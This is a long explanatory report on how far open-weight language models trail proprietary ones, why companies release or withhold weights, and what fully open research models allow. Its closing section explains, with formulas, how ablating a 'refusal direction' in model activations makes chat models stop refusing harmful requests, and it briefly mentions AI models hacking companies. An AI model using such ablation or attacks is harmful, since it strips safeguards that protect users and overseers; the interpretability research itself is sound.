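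Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task can be, in terms of the time a human expert needs, before a model fails half the time. By fitting trends to these data, Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months. For proprietary models the length doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months implies that the best proprietary model could do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model could:

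2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

For open-weight models, Mozilla found a doubling time of only 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and a similar forecast has already failed. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until it reached zero on that date. On 3 December, Raschka published his count, which found a gap of 93 days on the related index. Dborin himself had not believed the forecast. When he repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months.

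The strongest claim that the lag is shrinking comes from the consultancy SemiAnalysis. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the period since 2022 into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first proprietary model of each era. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo about 17 months after OpenAI released it. An updated R1 passed o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era, of models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Each lag is roughly half the one before.

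Three points make a fragile trend, and the last depends on the choice of opponent. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models needed six months to pass it. With that figure, the drop from 8.5 months is less than a third. Raschka's release-day lags show no halving at all:

| Model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
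| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |

The two counts are far apart for R1 because Cloutier and colleagues judged that the original R1 had not matched o1-preview on their benchmarks, whereas it had on Raschka's index. The two counts also answer different questions. Cloutier and colleagues measure how quickly rivals work out how to build a new kind of model after one company shows it is possible, and rivals may well be getting faster at this. By the time they succeed, the first company is usually selling something better.

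Small differences in score can also change the measured lag by months. In a televised debate on 4 December, the politician Marine Le Pen said the French company Mistral was six to eight months behind the Americans. The site Frandroid checked her claim using the same look-back method, according to HeadTopics' *Mistral AI*. Mistral Large 4 scored 85.0 on Frandroid's scale. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached exactly that score in February, which gives a lag of eight months. GPT-5.2 had come within about a point of it the previous December, and counting from then gives 10.5 months.

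### Targeted benchmarks

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Cloutier and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their combined tests, but they preferred Fable for their daily work, which they also attribute to the software that Anthropic sells around the model. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the private ones.

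Amazon (2026) published a similar comparison when it launched Ergo. It tested several models on public benchmarks and on tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of Ergo's training.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (%) | Best proprietary model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public) | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public) | 29.3 | 69.9 |
| ProgramBench (public) | 24.1 | 68.8 |
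| AI SWE (Amazon's, private) | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's, private) | 13.1 | 72.6 |

K3.1 Pro's results suggest that it is as good as its rivals at moderately difficult work and much worse at work that is long or very hard. It beat every proprietary model on one public test but lost by nearly 27 points on Amazon's private programming tasks. Targeting of public tests may partly explain that difference, but K3.1 Pro also lost by 40 points or more on two public tests of especially difficult programming work: ProgramBench, in which a model must recreate a program without seeing its source code, and FrontierSWE. The widest gap was on Amazon's longest tasks.

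Amazon had an interest in these results. Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on all of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the four public benchmarks in the table. Tasks from Amazon's businesses may resemble those Ergo was trained on, even if the exact tasks were new to it. That is a reason to doubt Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro, but not the much larger lead of the proprietary models over both. Even on the private programming tasks, K3.1 Pro narrowly beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, so the gap there is months rather than years.

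### Unreleased models

Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Cloutier and colleagues give some idea of the difference. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, finished training in mid-February, as they suppose, Anthropic had it for 114 days before releasing Fable. Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. Counting from the end of Mythos's training instead, Ergo was

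175 + 114 = 289 days

behind, or about nine and a half months.

This figure overstates the gap between the two companies, because Amazon must also have spent some time testing Ergo before it released the weights. The right count depends on the purpose: a customer cares about what is on sale, while someone who wants to know how long only a few groups will have a dangerous ability should count from the day the first laboratory had it.

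### What an average leaves out

Open-weight models can lag by three or four months overall but by much longer in a particular kind of work. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) describes timed games of the board game Risk in which models had to plan, work through the phases of a turn and act before time ran out. Kimi K2.6, the model before K3, did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released 10 to 13 months earlier. Mozilla reports that when models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%.

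Even Moonshot's own results show weak areas of this kind in K3.1 Pro. The model scored 38.1% on scientific work at a command line, compared with 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. IT之家 reports that after about 17,500 sessions on Agent Arena, which rates models by how real users react during long tasks, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but only 13th overall.

The weak areas may persist because proprietary developers could train their models continuously on feedback from users, a possibility that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, raises in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). A developer that releases its weights learns nothing from people who run the model on their own machines, though Moonshot would learn something from the customers who pay to use K3 as a service. Lambert thinks the long-term gap depends more on money than on ability. In *Why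 the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (4 December), Qian observed that Chinese models had stayed months behind on general benchmarks throughout the past year, even as people kept saying China was about to catch up.

### Running a model of this size

At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the weights of K3 or K3.1 Pro would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights stored in about four bits each, which cuts the total to roughly 1.4 terabytes. That is still far too much for any consumer graphics card. Dell's copy of the model card lists a server with NVIDIA B300 processors as compatible. Moonshot recommends serving the model on linked systems of at least 64 accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis.

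At the $2 per processor-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, renting 64 processors would cost $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million a year, and newer chips cost more. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of K3's output. Leaving aside the smaller charge for input, a user would have to generate about 8.5 million tokens every hour, day and night, before renting became cheaper than paying Moonshot. A large company or a national laboratory might generate that many, but a university group or a volunteer group like the one that built GPT-NeoX-20B would not.

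Ergo is easier to run. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, and its smallest version needs four NVIDIA GB300 processors, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. That version is a 626-gigabyte download, as eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* reports. Even so, developers in Mozilla's survey named infrastructure cost more often than any other difficulty with open models.

Most people who want to use K3 therefore have to send their requests to a company that runs it, much as they would with a proprietary model. But because the weights are open, they can switch hosts and keep the same model if one raises its price or closes. In July, Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The weights had not yet been released, so no other company could offer K3.

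Competition among hosts can also lower prices, though Moonshot's licence weakens this benefit by requiring any large host to get the company's agreement. Demand for hosted open-weight models is high. In August 2026, they made up eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts.

These users do not get the privacy of running a model on their own machine, and they can study or alter the weights only as far as the host allows. To get that privacy and control, they need a smaller model, which performs worse. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where K3 scored 57, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server was ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single processor was 23 points below. For someone with one processor, the lag is much longer than the 93 days that Raschka measured for K3.1 Pro.

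## How companies that aim at AGI argue for open or closed release

A company that publishes a model's weights gives competitors a model that may have been very expensive to train. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all done this and given AGI as a reason. OpenAI also aims at AGI, but has given it as a reason to publish less. They disagree partly because some worry more that a few people will control very powerful AI, and others that nobody will be able to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), called these the political problem and the control problem, and found that openness tends to help with the first and hurt the second.

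### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its launch as a non-profit laboratory on 11 December 2015, saying it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). It encouraged its researchers to publish and offered to share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to release every model.

Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, argued in an email to his co-founders that this openness should not last. He was discussing an article about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. He wrote that if this happened, and if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said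 the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company, as evidence that he had never expected it to open-source AGI. The post cuts off the quotation before a clause that VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* includes. In that clause, Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" because it would help with recruitment. Readers of the founding announcement could not have known that OpenAI's research director regarded openness as temporary.

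The need for money soon became another reason for closed release. In early 2017 OpenAI estimated how much compute AGI would need and concluded that it would have to raise billions of dollars a year. Donors gave the non-profit less than $140 million in total. That July, Sutskever thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, according to the emails in OpenAI's later account of its quarrel with Musk. The founders agreed that they needed a company that could take investors' money but disagreed about who should run it, and Musk left.

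In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much it published. It also feared a race to AGI that would leave no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first. Willison compared successive versions of OpenAI's tax filing and found that, in the same year, it removed a pledge to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

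Altman's later statements about open weights focus more on competitors. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email, disclosed in Musk's lawsuit, in which Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wanted to do so before Stability AI, a start-up that published open models, or anyone else did. He expected the release to discourage others from publishing similar models and to make it harder for new projects to get funding. A company can thus publish weights to weaken other open developers. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time, and it released its next open-weight language models, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

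On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing weights. He answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority (Willison, 2025), though news reports often left this out. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) connected the remark with the shock of R1. The connection is plausible because a competitor had just given away something close to what OpenAI was selling, and because Altman's answer contains no argument about AGI.

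### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company meant to build general intelligence and open-source it responsibly. He gave his reasons in a July letter, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. According to NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model*, he argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that researchers and regulators could examine them more easily than closed ones.

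Zuckerberg also openly gave a business reason. Apple decides which apps may run on iPhones and takes a share of what they earn. Shibu (2024) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* that Meta's experience with this control was behind much of his support for open AI. He did not want Meta to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. Meta also had no large cloud business for selling models, so it gave up less revenue by publishing them than Google or Microsoft would have.

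By July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had become more cautious about open release. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he still wanted to share the benefits widely, but he expected superintelligence to raise "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Since then, it has released weaker models openly and kept its strongest ones closed.

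| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Published |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, small enough for a personal computer | Published |
| 12 October 2026 | Wonder and Wonder Full | Kept |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Published |

According to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), Meta promised in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. By the time Muse Spark Open appeared, Meta had announced Wonder, which it said rivalled the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude (ETV Bharat, *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*, 2026).

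Along with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg published a much longer defence of openness, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single superintelligence can be good to everyone, because people want incompatible things, so safety has to come from a balance of power. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He thinks it would be most dangerous for the leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

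Most of this is an argument for giving people access, which a company can do through an app. About weights, he promises only to resume releasing "some open source models soon". Meta can withdraw an app, but not weights that people have downloaded. If individuals need a check on powerful institutions, and Meta is one, his argument is also a reason to publish Wonder.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

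The fullest statement of DeepSeek's position comes from an unauthenticated record of what Liang Wenfeng purportedly told investors on 20 May 2026. In July, Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) reprinted the text from a file circulating on WeChat. The editors warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that they had not heard the recording. The text, which speech-recognition software produced and an AI system tidied, did not distinguish between speakers. According to The Standard, the state-owned outlet Yicai also reported the meeting from a transcript, but its report adds little corroboration if both outlets used the same file.

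In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek manages its staff through a shared purpose, without performance targets, and that this purpose requires openness. He also says that AI might one day account for a tenth of humanity's economic output, and that nobody could keep that much for themselves because others would find ways to stop them. He therefore thinks DeepSeek is more likely to reach AGI if it limits its own share, including through open release and low prices.

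He cites DeepSeek's own record as evidence. The company started with little money and few chips, and he says he can't otherwise explain its success. But good engineering could also explain it, and the companies that kept their weights private have done at least as well, holding the lead throughout 2026.

The restraint is real but leaves room for profit. Liang says DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its servers in about ten months, and that it could double them without losing many customers. If a server lasts three years and prices hold, it brings in

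36 ÷ 10 = 3.6

times what it cost, before electricity and salaries. Over five years it brings in six times its cost. When someone at the meeting objected that this was too much, Liang agreed that there was room for cuts. He added that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would probably have costs several times higher if they ran the models. If so, DeepSeek can publish its weights without losing much business to other hosts.

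He promised to keep DeepSeek's strongest models open. *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026) reports that he also said the company would use the same models internally as it releases to the public. This policy would be much stricter than Meta's and closer to what Zuckerberg's argument requires.

When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, it called an open ecosystem "the best soil" for growing AGI, according to the state-run Global Times. Moonshot did not explain in the statement how the ecosystem would help. Its licence for K3.1 Pro requires large hosts to reach a separate agreement with the company, so the ecosystem is less open to competitors than to users and researchers.

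Liang said that openness seemed forced at the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, but was the original intention at DeepSeek. This is a competitor's impression, and he gave no evidence for it. Outsiders can't observe a company's intentions, so better evidence would be whether it keeps publishing its best model once customers would pay a high price for it.

### Whether openness brings AGI sooner

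Moonshot's slogan is easiest to defend as a claim about speed. Bostrom examined a similar claim when he asked what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and ideas. In the short term, more people could use existing methods at almost no extra cost. The longer-term effect depends on whether one laboratory chooses to be open or a rule forces all of them to be. A rule would reduce duplicated work, but it would also reduce the profit companies could expect from discoveries, so they might spend less on research. One laboratory's decision would not change everyone's incentives in this way, so he thought it would probably speed progress, especially if the work was theoretical, though he also cited an economic model in which free research displaces more commercial research than it replaces.

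Published work helped the projects in this report. Gokaslan and Cohen used Grover's code, EleutherAI found rotary embeddings on a Chinese blog, and other developers adopted DeepSeek's GRPO. Openness may still have prevented some commercial research, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept investing after free models appeared.

It is harder to show that getting AGI sooner would be good. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so an early superintelligence that cured diseases would greatly benefit people alive now. But it would also leave less time to learn how to control it. Safety researchers already share most of their work, so further openness would speed up the rest of AI research more than theirs. Bostrom considered these effects fairly small because he expected openness to change the speed of progress only modestly. He was more concerned about how openness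 would change the competition.

### Whether wide access divides power

Musk defended OpenAI in 2015 by arguing, as Zuckerberg does now, that if everyone has powerful AI, no small group can dominate the rest. Bostrom agreed that openness makes such a monopoly less likely. But once everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining advantages are data and computing power, which are easier to buy. Openness would then favour people and governments that are already rich.

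Liang's remarks on compute support this. He called it DeepSeek's biggest constraint, and according to Huxiu's summary of the transcript, the company has the equivalent of about 20,000 NVIDIA H-series processors, roughly a tenth of what the leading American labs have. When DeepSeek publishes a method, a lab with ten times the hardware can run ten times as many experiments with it. Publishing weights spreads power further than publishing methods, because it also shares the result of the training. Even so, anyone who receives K3 needs expensive machines to run it, and far more of them to train its successor.

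Zuckerberg concedes a version of this problem. He imagines an AI that improves itself until it gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of computing power. Suppose its owner has a share s of the world's compute. The owner then has more effective compute than everyone else combined if

100 × s > 1 − s,

that is, if s is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. Several companies could plausibly own that much. Publishing the improvement would restore the balance, so this is a good argument for openness at exactly the point where Sutskever wanted secrecy. Yet Zuckerberg does not propose publishing it. He hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time, and that they will devote most of their compute to serving individuals.

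Zuckerberg's comparison with lawyers also assumes that equal tools cancel out. In court they may, because each side has one lawyer and a judge decides. Bostrom's counterexample is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and ruinously expensive to defend against. If a technology favours attack, every additional person who has it adds to the danger, even if defenders have it too. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will have more compute, and for biology he proposes controlling physical materials and developing cures faster. These measures could help, but they rely on institutions that restrict people, which equal access to AI does not provide. According to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, the essay also omits the large middle ground in which everyone has some access but a few have much more.

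The control problem is a further difficulty for Zuckerberg, who expects many agents, each loyal to a different person, to keep one another in check. Nine years earlier, Bostrom had argued that having many AIs would not necessarily protect people, just as competition among humans did not protect the other hominid species. If the AIs are copies or slight variations of one design, they may also share the same flaw. Openness makes this more likely because developers build on the same code, and open weights make it even more likely because thousands of products can start from one model.

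Zuckerberg argues that people will use personal agents only if they trust them, so if billions of people use them, their alignment problem must have been solved. But people's trust is evidence about the tasks they can check, and little evidence of how a system would behave once it was much more capable than they are. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

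### Whether a close race prevents caution

Bostrom's main argument against openness is that it shortens the lead of the most advanced developer. Suppose a laboratory has built a very advanced AI and needs six more months to make it safe. It can stop and do the work if it is a year ahead, but if it is only two months ahead, a less careful competitor will pass it. A developer also needs a comfortable lead to accept a safe system that is slower or weaker than an unsafe one.

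A larger number of competitors makes things worse, since one reckless developer is enough. If each of n competitors has an independent probability p of going ahead without safeguards, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each competitor independently has a 10% chance of releasing its model openly, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three competitors and 88% with twenty. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why adding cautious developers does not make the group as a whole cautious.

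The measured lags of 2026 suggest that this situation has arrived. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, so a six-month pause would have lasted about four months longer than the lead. Competition between closed developers was also a cause. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, neither of which had public weights, were close on most tests. Even if every open developer had stopped, Anthropic could not have paused alone for six months without expecting OpenAI to pass it. Closing the weights would reduce the number of competitors and make an agreement among them easier, but it would not give any one of them Bostrom's comfortable lead.

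Zuckerberg accepts this description of the race but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that rivals copy innovations within months, that a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American models by even one month could let foreign ones get ahead. He allows that taking longer over safety might be wise if American companies led by more than a few months. But in the same essay he defends distillation and open-weight models, which help competitors catch up, so his policy would tend to prevent the lead that he says might justify caution.

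In his 2016 email, Sutskever worried that sharing science would help someone unscrupulous with overwhelming hardware. That argument is weaker now, because the owners of such hardware are mostly large companies and states, which can afford their own research and would gain less from OpenAI's. But his argument is stronger when applied to finished weights, because people who receive them do not need the hardware to train a model. Open release therefore reaches many more people than he had in mind, including those that EleutherAI's argument about well-funded villains left out.

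### Who pays for open models

The simplest argument for keeping weights private is that companies need to recover the cost of building AGI, which OpenAI realized in 2017 would be billions of dollars. Investors expect to be paid back, and few customers will pay a high price for an open model that another host can offer for less. Bostrom traced the general form of this argument to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that a temporary monopoly raises prices now but gives companies a reason to invent new products.

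He also described an exception, in which a company can profit from an idea it gives away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company that invents a better way of extracting ore still gains from its own deposits, even if others copy the technique. For Meta, that asset is its social networks, which PPC Land reports brought in $59.36 billion from advertising in one recent quarter. Meta's capital spending in the second quarter was $31.08 billion, or more than $10 billion a month, and $10 billion is about what Sutskever once thought all the hardware for AGI would cost. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that the advertising income lets Meta charge less than laboratories that live on selling access to their models. DeepSeek's equivalent asset is its ability to run models cheaply.

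OpenAI and Anthropic own less of this kind, and publishing their best models would hurt them more. Each company's principles therefore fit its source of income fairly well. This is a reason to examine the principles carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, for instance, agrees with Zuckerberg that open AI is important but objects that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's version.

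Whether a company is ahead or behind also seems to matter. Meta released its models openly while they were behind, and kept Muse Spark closed when it had nearly caught up. Nolan suggests that Meta's return to open release may be an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Altman expressed regret about OpenAI's policy just after DeepSeek's R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1. Safety could also explain this pattern, because an open model from a company that is behind adds less to what people can already do than one from the leader would. The two explanations have different implications for what a company should do when it takes the lead. DeepSeek would be the best test, because it has promised to publish its strongest models regardless.

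Openness can also help companies recruit and keep researchers. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and Bostrom thought this gave laboratories a selfish reason to let them. Sutskever had made the same point in private. Liang claims that DeepSeek loses far fewer people than its competitors, and that staff cheered when he cut the price of one model to a quarter. But good pay, plentiful hardware and an interesting problem can evidently make up for secrecy. Leo Gao left EleutherAI, which published nearly everything, for OpenAI, which by then published much less, because he could pursue his own research there.

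### If language models do not lead to AGI

All of these companies assume that better language models are at least part of the way to AGI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, disagrees. He thinks that systems trained to predict text lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that researchers will need a different design, built around predicting what happens in the world. Liang reportedly holds nearly the opposite view, regarding such world models as useful applications and seeing a path from reasoning to agents, then to continual learning, self-improvement and finally robots.

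LeCun has also given a mathematical reason for doubt. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and it can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

(1 − e)^n.

The formula assumes that no error can be corrected, so with an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be right only 0.7% of the time. R1's solutions often ran to thousands of tokens, yet it solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME at the first attempt. For the formula to allow that at 5,000 tokens, R1 could make a fatal error only about once in 22,000 tokens. The formula fails because R1 noticed many of its mistakes and went back to correct them.

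Results from 2026 also count against the broader claim about planning. GPT-6 Astra, running with software that preserved its reasoning, scored nearly perfectly in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, and the most reliable proprietary models usually completed the long network attack in the British and American tests. These systems are no longer pure text predictors, because their developers added reinforcement learning, tools and external memory. A defender of LeCun could argue that the results therefore don't refute his claim, but the claim would then apply only to an early form of training that the leading companies no longer rely on by itself.

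His point about memory has held up better. Demis Hassabis named continual learning as an unsolved problem in 2026, and Liang calls it the next major problem. Both expect to solve it by extending the present approach, but nobody has yet shown whether they can.

If LeCun is right, publishing a language model would not give anyone AGI, so Sutskever's fear would not apply to it. Keeping one secret would not give a company control of AGI either, so there would be less reason to fear a monopoly. LeCun has long supported open release, but his view raises a problem that Bostrom described. If the world already has plenty of hardware and lacks only one decisive idea, even a small group that added that idea to a large body of published research could pull ahead of everyone else, and openness would make this more likely.

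Even if AGI is in doubt, the question of what to do with existing models remains, because an attacker does not need AGI to break into a company's network. K3.1 Pro is already good at turning known browser flaws into working attacks, and anyone with suitable machines can download and run it.

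## OLMo and Pythia: what research gains from open data, code and weights

People who download Kimi K3.1 Pro can examine all its weights, but nobody outside Moonshot can look up the text it was trained on. A few non-profit and academic groups publish their training text and code as well as their weights. Their models are weaker than Moonshot's, but researchers can use them to study why a model behaves as it does and check their explanations against its training data.

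### What the groups publish

Pythia, which EleutherAI released in 2023, is a set of 16 models made for experiments. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set of eight, every model processed the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. EleutherAI saved each model before training, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every thousandth step. That makes

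1 + 10 + 143 = 154

checkpoints, or saved copies, per model. EleutherAI publishes them with the order of the data, so a researcher can find out exactly what a model had processed by any checkpoint.

The largest Pythia model took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP to train, by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, or 7% of GPT-3's training compute. One set of eight models took about 136,000 A100 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, both sets would cost roughly $540,000.

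The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) wants its Olmo models (earlier spelled OLMo) to be useful products as well as research material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released their weights, intermediate checkpoints, training logs, and the code for data cleaning, training and testing. It also published a pool of 9 trillion tokens and the 5.9 trillion it selected from that pool for pretraining. People with little computing power can use samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens.

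The 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 processors:

56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million.

Pretraining took 47 of those days. The total includes crashes and repeated post-training runs with different settings, which DeepSeek left out of its figures for V3 and R1. It does not include salaries or the experiments on smaller models that Ai2 used to work out its method. After the first release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, for about $226,000 at the same price, and called the result Olmo 3.1.

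Olmo 3 still depends in part on proprietary models, because OpenAI's models generated its roughly 229,000 examples of using software tools. Ai2 published these examples, so others can reuse them, but no one can regenerate them in the same way once OpenAI retires the models. Ai2's post-training lead acknowledges in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that such recipes use distillation from both open and closed models.

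The largest recent release of this kind came in September 2026, when Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models published six K2 Horizon models. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them per token. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the institute's founder, Eric Xing, wanted to show regulators that open models can perform competitively. The day after the launch, KIberblick's *K2 Horizon* (2026) noted that the promised training data was still missing. By November, Xing's *K2-Horizon* (2026) listed the data as available, along with logs, code and checkpoints from every stage. The release also includes the software that generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text.

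### How Olmo scores

Olmo 3.1, from December 2025, is still Ai2's strongest language model. Ettinger and colleagues compared it with two open-weight models of the same size: Alibaba's Qwen 3, and an older Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

| Test (% correct) | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen 3 32B | R1-distilled Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.6 | 80.8 | 70.3 |
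| AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 23.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 61.8 |

Olmo 3.1 equals Qwen 3 in competition mathematics and follows exact instructions much better, but it scores ten points lower in graduate-level science. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about six times as much text, which probably explains some of the gap. Both AIME mathematics exams took place before Ai2 finished Olmo 3.1, so its training data could include their questions. Outsiders can check this by searching the training text, which they can't do with most models.

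Ai2 (2025) reported that Olmo 2, the previous generation, had outperformed the proprietary models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Olmo 3.1's 80.6% on the 2024 AIME is slightly above the 79.2% that OpenAI had reported for o1 a year earlier. But proprietary models kept improving, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were scoring above 92% on the hardest GPQA questions.

K2 Horizon is more recent and much larger. Its biggest model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had scored 57. A researcher who insists on full openness therefore has to use a model that scores well below the best open-weight ones, which are months behind the frontier.

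### Experiments through an interface and with the weights

A paid interface is enough to show that a system can do something at least once. If the system produces a valid proof, the proof stays valid even after the company changes the model. Researchers can also use the interface to study how people respond to the products they use. Michaelov and colleagues accept both uses, but point out how much researchers miss when they receive only text.

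Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a woman who has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would work but water would not. To test whether a model has learned this, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water", even if its first choice would be "clothes". Asking the model which word is better would instead test its ability to answer questions about sentences. Some companies report probabilities for the words their model wrote, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current proprietary model that gives them for words the researcher chooses.

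With the weights, a researcher can also read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues used this to study how chat models refuse harmful requests. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at the end of each instruction. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

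r = mean activation for harmful instructions − mean activation for harmless ones

The result is a list of numbers that defines a direction in the model's internal space. At this point they had only a correlation, because harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways. To test whether the direction caused the refusals, they removed it from the activations while the model was running:

x′ = x − (x · u) u

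Here x is an activation and u is r scaled to length 1. The product x · u is the component of x in the direction of u, and the subtraction sets it to zero without changing the rest of x. With this component removed, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers instead added r to the activations, the models refused harmless requests.

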